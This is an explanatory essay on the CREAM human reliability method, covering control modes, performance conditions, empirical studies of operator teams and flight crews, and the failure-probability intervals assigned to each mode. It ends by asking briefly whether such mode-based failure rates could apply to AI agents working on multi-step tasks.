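# CREAM: performance conditions, control modes, and whether mode-based failure rates suit AI systems

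## What problem was CREAM built to solve?

The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) is a procedure for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task, and for working out why they failed after an accident. It belongs to human reliability analysis (HRA), the field that makes such estimates for tasks that matter for safety. Erik Hollnagel, a researcher on how people and machines work together, wrote the method up for system designers and risk analysts. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)* (Hollnagel, 1998) gives the full account. By then HRA was more than thirty years old, and the nuclear industry had shaped most of it.

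### Why a risk assessment needs a number for people

In the mid-1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission judged a reactor design by whether it could survive every accident the commission thought credible. This method couldn't show whether some combinations of small failures might be more likely than the large single failures the commission considered. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes how such doubts led the commission to order the first large probabilistic risk assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Such an assessment identifies the sequences of events that could end in a severe accident and estimates the probability of each.

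After a cooling pipe breaks, emergency pumps must start, and operators must later switch the cooling system to recirculate its water. Either step can fail, so a risk assessment needs a failure probability for each. Suppose, for illustration, that the pumps fail to start once in 1,000 attempts and the crew fails to make the switch once in 100. The crew then contributes about ten times as much to the risk as the pumps do, and an assessment that left the crew out would miss most of the risk.

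The number at the crew's fork is a human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives a working range from 1 in 100,000 for very reliable actions to 1 for certain failure, with skilled actions usually between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

The Reactor Safety Study had little to base such numbers on. According to Forester and colleagues, its analysts found neither a suitable method nor experts willing to say whether operators would fail to start recirculation, but supplied probabilities for a few cases anyway. A review by the Lewis Commission criticised the thin data and the uncertainty about how people behave in an accident. In March 1979, six months after that review, operators at the Three Mile Island plant misunderstood the state of their reactor and shut off the flow of water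 into its cooling system, and part of the core melted. Over the following decade, researchers produced a series of new HRA methods, many of them aimed at similar misdiagnoses.

Advocates of HRA often cite the share of accidents caused by human error, such as 51% of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, or 60 to 90% of system failures across industries. These figures depend heavily on what counts as human error. In *Human Reliability Analysis*, Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009) attribute 38% of 172 error conditions in a survey of drinking-water failures to human error and another 36% to latent design mistakes. People also make the design mistakes, so the human share is 74% if those are included. Hollnagel made the same point about the nuclear figure, which he thought was too low.

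### The multiplier model

Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented the first formal HRA method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a symposium in 1962. According to Boring, who interviewed Swain for his history, Swain's group spent the 1960s collecting error data, mostly to support nuclear weapons assembly, and then adapted the method to power plants. The finished handbook came out in 1983. An analyst who follows it breaks a job into steps, looks up a base error probability for each, and adjusts it for the circumstances.

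The adjustment uses performance-shaping factors, which are features of the person, task or setting that raise or lower the error probability, such as a shortage of time, a badly laid-out display or good training. Methods include anywhere from one factor (usually the time available) to about fifty.

Most methods then multiply. In a multiplier model each condition scales a base failure rate by its own factor:

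HEP = base rate × factor 1 × factor 2 × …

Suppose an operator misreads a certain kind of display once in 100 attempts, a base rate of 0.01. Time pressure multiplies the rate by 5 and poor lighting multiplies it by 2, giving 0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.1, or one failure in ten. A factor below 1, perhaps for good training, would lower the result. Each factor acts independently, so time pressure makes failure five times as likely whether the lighting is good or bad. The product can also exceed 1. With a base rate of 0.2, the same two factors give 2, which is not a probability, so the analyst has to reduce it by hand.

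Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) looked for experimental evidence behind the choice of multiplication in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*. Working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they reviewed the literature and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied HRA methods. The interviewees generally attributed multiplication to historical convention. Nearly all of them believed that conditions influence one another, although most methods treat the conditions as independent. The results of the few papers that directly compare ways of combining the effects tend to support adding them.

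Multiplying the factors and adding them can give considerably different results. For most conditions, the commission's own newer method adds up each factor's excess over 1, so factors of 5 and 2 give 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and an HEP of 0.06, compared with 0.1 when the factors are multiplied. The gap is much larger for five conditions with a factor of 3 each, which raise the base rate 243 times if multiplied and 11 times if added. Baweja and colleagues consider the question unsettled and call for experiments that vary several conditions together.

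Because these probabilities span five powers of ten, analysts usually compare them on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold change covers the same distance. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 1, the values 0.0001 and 0.001 are almost indistinguishable, although one task fails ten times as often as the other. The logarithmic scale also suits the multiplier model, since multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms. In the example above, −2 (for 0.01) plus 0.7 (for 5) plus 0.3 (for 2) equals −1, the logarithm of 0.1. On this scale, the midpoint between 0.001 and 0.1 is 0.01, a factor of ten from either end, whereas the ordinary average of about 0.05 is fifty times the lower end and half the upper one. *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (Bedford and Bayley, 2008) uses this scale to test CREAM's numbers.

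### Hollnagel's objection

A multiplier model gives each action a base failure rate and then adjusts it for the circumstances. Hollnagel thought this was backwards. In the abstract of a later paper, *Human Reliability Assessment in Context* (2005), he traces the approach to the origins of HRA as an add-on to the risk assessment of hardware. Engineers can divide a cooling system into pumps and valves and give each a failure rate, and analysts did the same with the actions that make up people's work. Hollnagel argues that human work cannot be divided this way. He reads accident studies as showing that failures depend on the context, so he thinks analysts should look for variation in the context rather than a probability for each action.

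Three Mile Island illustrates what he had in mind. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control room light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Forester and colleagues stress that the operators acted reasonably given their mistaken picture of the plant. A good error rate for "misreads an indicator light" would not have left an analyst any better prepared, because the problem was not a misreading. Forester and colleagues find a similar pattern in the Chernobyl accident and in the 1982 crash of an Air Florida jet in Washington. In each case, the system was in an unusual state, and the people running it did not understand that state and discounted evidence of it.

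Sometimes it is hard to say whether an error occurred. *Context and human reliability analysis* (Dougherty, 1993) describes how operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant held off on a drastic emergency procedure, which no plant had ever carried out, because they trusted another plan already under way. The plan worked, but the regulator shut the plant for 14 months over the violation, while the utility rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had done. Dougherty calls their decision unsafe, since a meltdown was possible, but not an error, and even thinks it was the best choice. An analysis using an HEP for "fails to follow the procedure" would have counted it as a failure.

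Swain's handbook has a long chapter on the influences that shape performance, and Boring points out that it discusses context and cognition at some length. Hollnagel disputed how context enters the calculation, and whether it modifies a failure rate that exists without it or determines the rate in the first place. Dougherty was sympathetic to Hollnagel and credited him with the phrase "contextual" HRA, but objected that in 1993 the approach had no means of producing the numbers a plant risk assessment needs. He also suspected that once somebody supplied the numbers, the approach might be hard to distinguish from older ones that weight a list of influences, because there was so little data to separate them.

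### First and second generation

Dougherty also called for a "second generation" of HRA, a term Adhikari and colleagues credit to him. In 1997, he remarked in *Human errors of commission revisited* that few had taken up the call at first. Within a few years, several candidates were in print, including CREAM and ATHEANA, a method sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. THERP and its contemporaries became known in retrospect as the first generation.

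Nobody has fixed the boundary between first and second generation methods. Hollnagel drew it at cognition, arguing that the older methods left thinking out of their list of influences. ATHEANA's developers drew it at context. Others look at whether a method covers errors of commission (doing something harmful), since the older methods dealt mainly with errors of omission (leaving out a required step). Many practitioners simply go by date. Boring shows how badly these tests agree by applying them to SPAR-H, a 2005 method that counts as first or second generation depending on the test. The newer label doesn't guarantee quality either. Boring notes that THERP is still widely and successfully used, while some second generation methods have found few users.

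### What CREAM offered in 1998

Hollnagel argued for a new method because work had changed. In *CREAM*, an introduction from about 2002, he explains that modern technology had left operators with less "doing" and more "thinking", so their work involved fewer manual skills and routine steps and more diagnosis and planning. An analyst should therefore find the parts of a job that depend on thought, determine the conditions that make thought unreliable, express the consequences in a form that a plant risk assessment can use, and recommend changes to those conditions.

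CREAM uses the same classification of failures and their causes to predict how a planned task might go wrong under given conditions and to trace what people did in an accident back to its causes. This shared vocabulary at least makes it possible to compare predictions with accidents. Separate vocabularies would make it hard to apply lessons from accidents to predictions.

CREAM has two versions for prediction. The basic method is a quick screening procedure. The analyst rates nine features of the working situation, which Hollnagel called common performance conditions (CPCs), and uses the ratings to place the operator in one of four control modes, from strategic (the best) to scrambled (the worst). Each mode has its own range of failure probabilities. The method has no base rate for the action itself, so, as Bedford and Bayley note, any two tasks under the same conditions receive the same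 range. This is a mode-based model, in which conditions determine which of a few states the system is in and each state has its own failure rate.

The extended method is meant for the tasks that screening picks out. For each step, the analyst chooses the most likely type of failure, takes its base probability from a table, and multiplies it by weights for the nine conditions. Bedford and Bayley observe that the conditions now behave mathematically much like the performance-shaping factors of other methods. They set only the relative level of risk, whereas in the basic method they set the absolute level. Dougherty's suspicion was therefore right about the extended method, which is the version analysts use for precise figures. Hollnagel presented the numbers in both versions as plausible values, not as measurements.

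Hollnagel called CREAM obsolete in 2012, but *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists it alongside THERP as a technique for quantifying human error.

### The same choice for AI systems

We now need to estimate the failures of AI agents, as well as people, at multi-step tasks. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model that takes a sequence of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to complete a task. Its working conditions also vary. The instructions may be clear or muddled, the tools reliable or broken, and the task short or very long.

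CREAM's two versions give competing descriptions of what happens as performance conditions get worse. Suppose an agent fails at 1 task in 100, and two difficulties are added one after the other. If conditions scale its failure rate, each difficulty multiplies the rate by its own factor, perhaps raising it to 5 in 100 and then to 10 in 100. If conditions move the agent between states, the first difficulty may change almost nothing, and the second may move it into a state where it fails half the time. Testing the agent under only the first difficulty would give a fair idea of the danger if conditions scale the rate, but almost none if they move the agent between states.

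## What are the four control modes, and how does control degrade?

CREAM borrows its four control modes and its account of what moves people between them from the Contextual Control Model (COCOM). Hollnagel presented COCOM in *Human Reliability Analysis: Context and Control* (1993), five years before the CREAM book.

### Competence and control

Many earlier models described an operator's thinking as a series of steps, such as noticing a signal, identifying the state of the plant, choosing a goal and carrying out a procedure. Hollnagel considered these models too rigid to explain how flexibly operators work in a changing environment. Operators do follow regular sequences, but he attributed these to the situation and the operator's goals rather than to a fixed order in the mind.

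COCOM separates competence, what a person can do, from control, how the person chooses what to do next. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues describe two parts of competence in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*. The activity set contains the actions a person can carry out that make sense in the current situation. The template set contains the plans, procedures and rules of thumb that can guide those actions. For an operator in a process plant, closing a valve and calling up a pressure chart belong to the activity set, while the written alarm procedure belongs to the template set.

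Control determines which actions an operator chooses and in what order. The same operator can therefore perform well in the afternoon and badly at three in the morning with no change in competence, because the situation affects how they choose. More training in valves and procedures might not help much with this kind of failure.

### The four modes

Feigh and Pritchett, in *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, quote Hollnagel's 1993 description of control as a "continuous dimension", with a high degree of control at one end and little or none at the other. He divided it into four control modes.

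In the strategic mode, the operator looks well ahead and considers higher-level goals. They work out what might have caused the alarm, predict how each remedy would affect the plant over the next few hours, and compare the remedies before choosing one.

In the tactical mode, the operator follows a known rule or procedure. The operator plans beyond immediate needs but mostly extrapolates from the present situation.

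In the opportunistic mode, the operator chooses the next action from the current situation alone, based mainly on its most prominent features. The operator might deal with the loudest alarm first or try whatever worked last time. People sometimes do this deliberately to explore an unfamiliar problem, which Hollnagel called explorative control.

In the scrambled mode, the operator chooses the next action unpredictably or at random. The operator may be panicking and trying one control after another. Hollnagel acknowledged that it is paradoxical to call this a control mode, since it amounts to having no control.

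Hollnagel and David Woods summarised the differences in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), and Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012), in *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, reproduce their table:

| Control mode | Goals held | Time that seems available | Basis for the next action | Checking of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Models and predictions | Elaborate |
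| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Plans and experience | Detailed |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Habits and associations | Concrete |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Inadequate | Random | Rudimentary |

Feigh and Pritchett give a real example of this range. An operations manager at a large US airline may be responsible for 40 to 50 departures an hour. On a quiet day, the manager may consult colleagues, come up with several ways around a delay and choose between them. On a busy day with major disruptions, the same manager may simply run the whole fleet an hour late.

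The modes differ from the better-known scheme of the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who divided behaviour into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based levels. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) contrasts this scheme with COCOM, which is concerned with how reactive or proactive people are and emphasises time. The tactical mode, however, resembles Rasmussen's rule-based level. The number of modes is to some extent a choice. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) counts five, because it splits the tactical mode into attended and unattended versions.

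Hollnagel expected the two extremes to be rare and most work to involve a mix of tactical and opportunistic control. He and Woods declined to call any mode preferable in general, because the appropriate degree of control depends on the situation. CREAM does rank the modes by reliability, with strategic control highest.

### How control is lost and regained

Control depends mainly on how much time people think they have. Lindbom and colleagues describe what happens as that time shrinks. People search for less information and accept the first workable option instead of comparing several. They can no longer assess the situation well enough to pick the right procedure. A ringing alarm can pull them away from a plan, and eventually they can pursue only one basic goal, such as staying safe. They also stop predicting what will happen next and checking whether their last action worked.

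These effects reinforce themselves. Suppose the operator believes the plant will shut itself down in ten minutes, and a careful diagnosis takes six. The operator first closes the wrong valve and takes five minutes to notice and undo the mistake. The remaining five minutes are too short for a careful diagnosis, so the operator tries whatever the most prominent display suggests. This is more likely to be wrong, and another mistake would leave almost no time.

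A correct action reverses this decline by bringing the operator closer to the goal, so more time seems to be available and control increases. Stanton and colleagues add that the operator's sense of available time depends on the actual time, how fast the process changes, the operator's competence, organisational support and the interface. An operator who wrongly believes that time is short could therefore lose control even with plenty of time left.

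In a multiplier model, an analyst can represent time pressure as a factor, but usually sets it once for the whole task. In COCOM, time pressure grows or shrinks with the operator's own actions. This feedback magnifies small differences, so two equally competent operators with the same ten minutes available might end up in very different states if one makes an early slip. Performance could then change abruptly even if control varied smoothly.

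### A test with 24 teams

In 2001, Stanton and colleagues published what they considered the first independent test of COCOM. They examined whether observers could reliably sort a team's behaviour into the four modes and whether teams moved through the modes in order.

The experiment involved 96 people, about three quarters of them students, in 24 teams of four. After an hour of training, each team spent about an hour running a simulated gas network. Each member managed one of four areas, where demand could change at any time and members learned of changes only afterwards. They had to keep the pressure between 10 and 38 bar by adjusting the supply or using a storage tank. Changes to the total flow into the network carried heavy financial penalties, so the best solutions required the members to coordinate their adjustments.

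Half the teams worked in one room and half in separate rooms, connected by telephone and video. Within each half, six teams saw a three-dimensional picture of the network, and the other six saw a hexagon whose shape showed how far six measures were from their ideal values.

One researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the four modes. A second researcher coded three of the 24 tapes, chosen at random. The two sets of codes had a Spearman's rho of 0.793, where 1 means identical rankings. This suggests that both coders saw control rise and fall at similar moments. It doesn't show how often they chose the same mode, because rho would also be high if one coder consistently chose a mode one step below the other's.

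The table below counts the moves between each pair of modes. A move down is a loss of control, and a move up is a recovery:

| Pair of modes | Moves down | Moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic (skips one mode) | 2 | 0 |
| Tactical and scrambled (skips one mode) | 3 | 0 |
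| Strategic and scrambled (skips two modes) | 0 | 0 |

Of the 280 moves, 275 were between neighbouring modes. If teams leaving a mode had been equally likely to enter any of the other three, about 115 moves would have skipped a mode, so chance does not explain the pattern. The five moves that skipped a mode were all declines, and no team went directly between strategic and scrambled control. Stanton and colleagues count all five as contrary to COCOM, although their introduction allows for direct moves between tactical and scrambled control. If those moves are allowed, only the two from strategic to opportunistic control are exceptions.

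Teams recovered almost as often as they declined, with 127 moves up and 153 down. Moves between opportunistic and scrambled control were nearly even, with 44 down and 45 up. But teams left strategic control 19 times and regained it only five times, so recovery mostly meant a return to tactical control.

Control also varied with working conditions. Teams in the same room spent more time in tactical control than the separated teams with the hexagon display, and less time in scrambled control than the separated teams with the three-dimensional picture. The separated teams talked less, and some began with several minutes of silence. Their members tended to act alone, although the task rewarded coordination. The comparisons are small, with six teams in each group, but they fit Hollnagel's claim that the situation shapes how people choose their actions.

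### Separate modes or a continuum?

An orderly progression does not show that the four modes are separate states, because the same pattern would appear if control varied smoothly and the coders cut it into four bands. If someone recorded the outdoor temperature every minute as cold, cool, warm or hot, nearly all the changes would be between neighbouring labels, because temperature varies smoothly. Stanton and colleagues describe control as a moving continuum, in line with Hollnagel's description, and the coders had no label for a team halfway between two modes.

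The coding may also have produced some of the gradual progression between modes. The main coder was one of the researchers, and a coder who expects gradual progression may hesitate to mark a minute as scrambled right after a tactical one. Stanton and colleagues concede that they might have seen no direct moves between strategic and scrambled control because of quirks in their categories. They also suggest that the simulated network may never have changed fast enough to cause such a move.

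A better test would measure control on a continuous scale, such as how many minutes ahead a team was planning, without using the four labels. Values clustered around a few levels would favour separate modes, and evenly spread values would favour a continuum. Gray, Yong and colleagues worked on a related idea with 21 participants in *Measuring Temporal Awareness for Human-Aware AI*, and suggest that measures of how well people keep track of events over time could sort performance into the four modes.

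Stanton and colleagues mainly measured the time teams spent in each mode and the moves between modes. They also did not report how often teams failed in each mode. CREAM depends on failure rates that differ between modes, so even a perfect result on the order of the moves would support only part of the method.

### Fire officers and airline crews

Later researchers have mostly used the modes to describe people at work. It has proved difficult to identify a person's mode from the outside. Feigh and Pritchett wanted software that could adapt to an airline manager's mode, but they had earlier found no observable sign a computer could use to detect it. People could judge their own mode to some degree, so the researchers planned to let managers switch the software themselves.

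Lindbom and colleagues use a protocol, developed at Lund University, that combines observation with self-assessment to identify a team's control mode. In each five-minute interval, an observer checks four features of the team's behaviour, including how it seeks information and whether it follows a procedure. Afterwards, the team answers a questionnaire about things that are hard to observe, such as whether it had enough time. For each mode, the observer adds the share of observations that indicate it to the share of questionnaire answers that indicate it, then labels the interval with the mode that has the highest total.

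A pilot study tested the protocol on 22 experienced fire officers who were new to supporting an incident commander from a remote office. Two groups of eleven worked through a plane crash and an accident involving a truck with hazardous goods. In the plane crash, the first group stayed close to opportunistic control and fell into scrambled control three times, while the second group remained tactical throughout. Both groups were mostly tactical in the truck accident. The instructors also thought the second group did better and that both groups improved. However, the study did not check whether observers agreed with each other, and the instructors made the scenarios harder for teams that coped well.

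A label can jump from one interval to the next. Between minutes 25 and 30 of the plane crash, the first group scored 0.92 for opportunistic control, 0.45 for tactical and 0.31 for scrambled. In the next five minutes, it had trouble sharing information internally and stopped seeking any from outside, and the observer could not tell how it was choosing between options. Its scores became 0.56 for scrambled, 0.45 for tactical and 0.42 for opportunistic, so its label changed to scrambled, with tactical control, two steps higher, a fairly close second. The questionnaire answers were the same in both intervals, and only two of the four observations had changed. A plot of the labels would show a sudden loss of control, but the scores suggest a team with signs of several modes at once.

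In March 2026, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues published *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, a larger study of airline crews in a Dutch flight simulator. They used COCOM together with Hollnagel's later Extended Control Model, which has four simultaneous control loops. In these loops, crews set goals such as a destination, monitor the flight path, regulate things such as the speed further ahead, and make immediate adjustments to the aircraft.

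Twelve crews flew a Boeing 747 that had to abandon its landing, after which the autopilot stopped following the chosen heading and a bird strike disabled one engine and damaged two others. Aviation experts scored each crew on the share of expected actions it carried out. Woltjer and colleagues then assigned control modes to nine crews chosen from the lower and higher ends of those scores. Higher modes generally went with higher scores. The crew that managed the engines best carried out 71% of the expected actions and worked between tactical and strategic control, while the worst carried out 14% and went from opportunistic to scrambled control. Woltjer and colleagues present this as a rough correspondence, without statistical tests. Choosing crews from the extremes may also make the relationship look stronger than it is.

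The crews' use of time fits Hollnagel's account of how control is lost and regained. Crews generally reached tactical and strategic control by creating more time, then used that time to discuss the problem and check their actions. The crew that scored 14% turned towards the runway early and left itself too little time.

Ten more crews flew an Airbus A330 and had to choose a landing airport after a lightning strike, as bad weather approached Amsterdam. Woltjer and colleagues compared the choices of nine of these crews. The four that scored highest on anticipation all diverted to Brussels. Of the other five, four landed at Amsterdam, and the fifth diverted only after two attempts to land there. Some of the lower-scoring crews stayed focused on short-term problems, such as the engines and the descent, and discussed other airports only when they were close to Amsterdam.

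The Boeing results also complicate the idea that a crew is in one mode at a time. The raters assigned each of the nine crews a mode for managing the engines and another for flying the second approach. Only four of these 18 classifications name a single mode. The rest combine two neighbouring modes, either as a blend or as a shift from one to the other. One crew was opportunistic with the engines but moved from tactical to strategic control on the approach, although the two activities largely overlapped. It scored 29% for the engines and 75% for the approach. An analyst using CREAM's basic method would give both activities the same mode if the conditions were the same. Members of a team may also differ from one another in mode. Paladugu, Nijveldt and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Selection in Teams*, classified two-person teams and their individual members separately.

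Planning ahead does not always improve performance. In *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026), Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich had 37 people play an air traffic control game over three sessions at four levels of difficulty. Participants felt they had fewer mental resources on harder tasks and more after practice. The more resources they felt they had, the more they planned ahead, as COCOM predicts. Planning ahead improved performance on complex tasks when people felt they had the resources for it, but performance fell when they felt short of resources and chose a planning mode anyway. If this holds outside the game, the failure rate depends on both the mode and whether it suits the person's resources.

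## How do nine conditions select a control mode?

Researchers who study control modes usually watch people at work and label what they see. A risk analyst often can't do that, because the accident in question may never have happened. CREAM's basic method therefore infers the mode from the conditions under which people will work. The analyst follows six steps:

1. Break the job down into tasks.
2. Rate the nine common performance conditions, such as the quality of the interface and the time available.
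3. Adjust some of the ratings, because the conditions affect one another.
4. Count the conditions that improve reliability and the conditions that reduce it.
5. Look up the two counts in a diagram to find the control mode.
6. Read off the range of failure probabilities that belongs to that mode.

Besides using the result for screening, analysts can use it to see which conditions are worth improving, as Ahn and Kurt point out in *Application of a CREAM based framework to assess human reliability*.

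### Describing the task

A task analysis lists what a person has to do, in enough detail to judge the conditions for each part. Larouzee, Martin and Calmon (2023), in *Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT*, prepared one for inspectors who look for cracks in radiographs of welds at French nuclear plants. They observed work at two plants for two weeks, interviewed twenty technicians, engineers and managers, and then divided the interpretation of a radiograph into 31 small tasks, starting with switching on and checking the equipment.

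In a simpler case, a control-room operator in a process plant has to diagnose an alarm on a night shift. The operator notices the alarm, checks the related readings and works out what has gone wrong. In the basic method, the analyst uses this list of steps only to choose the right ratings.

### Rating the nine conditions

Each condition has two to four levels, and each level has one of three effects on reliability: improved, not significant or reduced. The table follows the version that Bedford and Bayley reproduce from Hollnagel's book. The last column gives the ratings for the operator on the night shift.

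| Condition | Improved | Not significant | Reduced | Night-shift operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of organisation | Very efficient | Efficient | Inefficient; deficient | Efficient |
| Working conditions | Advantageous | Compatible | Incompatible | Compatible |
| Interface and operational support | Supportive | Adequate; tolerable | Inappropriate | Tolerable |
| Procedures and plans | Appropriate | Acceptable | Inappropriate | Acceptable |
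| Number of simultaneous goals | (none) | Fewer than capacity; matching capacity | More than capacity | **More than capacity** |
| Available time | Adequate | Temporarily inadequate | Continuously inadequate | Temporarily inadequate |
| Time of day | (none) | Day | Night | **Night** |
| Training and expertise | Adequate, high experience | Adequate, limited experience | Inadequate | Adequate, limited experience |
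| Crew collaboration | Very efficient | Efficient; inefficient | Deficient | Efficient |

Two of the operator's conditions reduce reliability and none improves it. The number of goals and the time of day can never improve reliability, even when an operator has only one thing to do and is working at noon.

Some of the levels are less intuitive. An inefficient organisation reduces reliability, but an inefficient crew has no significant effect. The operator's shortage of time has no significant effect either, because it is only temporary. In COCOM, the time people think they have is the main influence on control, but CREAM treats time as one of nine equally weighted conditions.

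The levels are short labels, so analysts need some way to choose between them. Shirali, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Modifying a method for human reliability assessment based on CREAM-BN*, gave a 70-question questionnaire to the 62 employees of a unit in an Iranian petrochemical plant, and 60 returned it. The employees indicated, for example, how strongly they agreed that noise disturbed their work or that procedures were easy to access. The answers were fairly consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.78), but this doesn't show that two analysts would choose the same levels for the same plant.

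In *Human reliability analysis of high-temperature molten metal operation based on fuzzy CREAM*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) instead had four experts score each condition from 0 to 100 for 13 jobs at a Chinese steelworks. The researchers gave more weight to the experts with more experience and seniority.

### Adjusting for dependence

Hollnagel recognised that the conditions affect one another, so he added rules that can change four of the ratings. Shirali and colleagues explain that a rule applies only when the condition's first rating is "not significant". The rating then becomes "reduced" if enough related conditions reduce reliability, or "improved" if enough of them improve it. Wu and colleagues give the thresholds:

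| Condition that may change | Related conditions | Number that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions | Organisation, interface, available time, time of day, training | 4 of 5 |
| Number of goals | Working conditions, interface, procedures | 2 of 3 |
| Available time | Working conditions, interface, procedures, number of goals, time of day | 4 of 5 |
| Crew collaboration | Organisation, training | 2 of 2 |

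Suppose a crew collaborates efficiently, but the organisation is deficient and the training inadequate. The analyst then treats crew collaboration as deficient, so the number of conditions that reduce reliability rises from two to three. The night-shift operator's ratings do not change, because no rule applies. The rule for available time comes closest, but it needs four of its five related conditions to reduce reliability, and only two do.

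Bedford and Bayley found that the second of these rules can contradict Hollnagel's own table. If working conditions and the interface both improve reliability, the rule changes the number of goals to "improved", a level the table does not have for that condition. They therefore left the number of goals at "not significant" whenever the rule would have raised it.

The choice also affects available time. Two of its five related conditions, the number of goals and the time of day, have no "improved" level. Under Bedford and Bayley's correction, at most three of the five can improve reliability. The rule requires four, so it can never raise available time to "improved". If an analyst applies the original rule and carries the result forward, the number of goals can become the fourth. The contradiction could then add both the number of goals and available time to the count of improved conditions.

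### The control-mode diagram

The analyst counts the improved and reduced conditions and finds the matching cell in a diagram. The horizontal axis shows the number of reduced conditions, from 0 to 9. The vertical axis shows the number of improved conditions, from 0 to 7, because two of the nine can never count as improved.

The grid has 80 cells, but only 52 are possible because the numbers of improved and reduced conditions cannot add up to more than nine. With no improved conditions, anywhere from zero to nine can be reduced, which gives ten cells. Each additional improved condition removes one cell, leaving three when seven are improved. Shirali and colleagues also read 52 cells off the diagram. By Bedford and Bayley's count, the levels allow 31,104 combinations of ratings, so each cell covers many different situations.

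Strategic control occupies the corner of the diagram with many improved and few reduced conditions, and scrambled control occupies the opposite corner. Tactical and opportunistic control lie between them. The strategic region covers 17% of the diagram, or about nine of its 52 cells.

Published examples suggest that the borders between modes run roughly diagonally, so the net score (improved conditions minus reduced ones) is a fair guide to the mode. Wu and colleagues place five reduced and three improved conditions, a net score of −2, in opportunistic control. A shift supervisor in the petrochemical plant had two reduced conditions and one improved, a net score of −1, and was classed as tactical. Any good condition can therefore make up for any bad one, so an excellent crew offsets a missing procedure just as well as a confusing display.

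The night-shift operator has two reduced conditions and none improved, for a net score of −2, which is on the border between tactical and opportunistic. In their transcription of the diagram, Shirali and colleagues mark one or two reduced conditions, with none improved, as both modes, and three as opportunistic only. The example from Wu and colleagues has the same net score as the operator and is opportunistic. Taking the worse mode is also the cautious choice for a screening method, so the operator is best treated as opportunistic. In *A probabilistic approach for determining the control mode in CREAM*, Kim, Seong and Hollnagel (2006) later proposed giving each mode a probability instead of choosing one.

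### The four intervals

Each mode has an interval of failure probabilities, and the last column gives the midpoint of each interval on a logarithmic scale. Shirali and colleagues take these four midpoints from earlier studies and use them when they need a single failure probability for each mode.

| Control mode | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Highest ÷ lowest | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
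| Strategic | 0.000005 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.0002 |
| Tactical | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Opportunistic | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.07 |
| Scrambled | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.3 |

The night-shift operator's chance of failing to diagnose the alarm is therefore between 1 in 100 and 1 in 2.

The failure-rate intervals for neighbouring control modes overlap. Strategic and tactical control share the range from 0.001 to 0.01, tactical and opportunistic control share 0.01 to 0.1, and opportunistic and scrambled control share 0.1 to 0.5. A failure rate of 1 in 20 fits both tactical and opportunistic control, so a measured rate is often not enough to identify the mode. A worse mode also doesn't always mean more failures. One operator could fail 2% of the time under opportunistic control while another fails 8% of the time under tactical control, and both rates would be within the intervals.

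The midpoint failure probability rises by a factor of about 45 from strategic to tactical control, 7 from tactical to opportunistic and 4.5 from opportunistic to scrambled. Most of the gain in reliability therefore comes from moving from tactical to strategic control, and the strategic interval is also the widest.

The lower limit of the failure probability for strategic control differs between publications. Bedford and Bayley give 0.000005, while Wu and colleagues and Larouzee and colleagues both print 0.00005, ten times higher. The smaller number is probably right, because the midpoint Shirali and colleagues use fits only that limit, and the formula Wu and colleagues use for strategic control starts at −5.3, the base-10 logarithm of 0.000005.

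Larouzee and colleagues also say that CREAM's underlying model has empirical support, citing the experiment with 24 teams. But that experiment does not support these intervals, because it has no failure rates for each mode.

### Changing one condition at a time

The basic method responds to worsening conditions in steps. Suppose the night-shift operator starts with a better crew, which then declines, and later runs into a lasting shortage of time:

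| Situation | Reduced | Improved | Control mode | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew collaboration is very efficient | 2 | 1 | Tactical | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Crew collaboration is efficient (the original example) | 2 | 0 | Opportunistic, on the border | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Available time also becomes continuously inadequate | 3 | 0 | Opportunistic | 0.01 to 0.5 |

The first change moves the operator into a different mode and raises the midpoint of the interval sevenfold. The second leaves the interval unchanged, although it sounds more serious because the operator now never has enough time.

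The adjustment rules can speed up the decline. In the original example, available time is only temporarily inadequate and two conditions are reduced. If the interface becomes inappropriate, the number of reduced conditions rises to three. If the procedures become inappropriate too, it rises to four, made up of the interface, the procedures, the number of goals and the time of day. These are four of the five conditions related to available time, so the rule changes available time to "reduced" as well, which makes five.

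Inadequate training brings the number of reduced conditions to six. Working conditions may become the seventh, because four of the five conditions related to it are now reduced, namely the interface, the time of day, training and, after adjustment, available time. This depends on whether an adjusted rating counts when the analyst applies another rule, which Wu and colleagues do not specify in their statement of the rules. Three changes for the worse have added four or five reduced conditions, and the operator is now close to the scrambled corner of the diagram.

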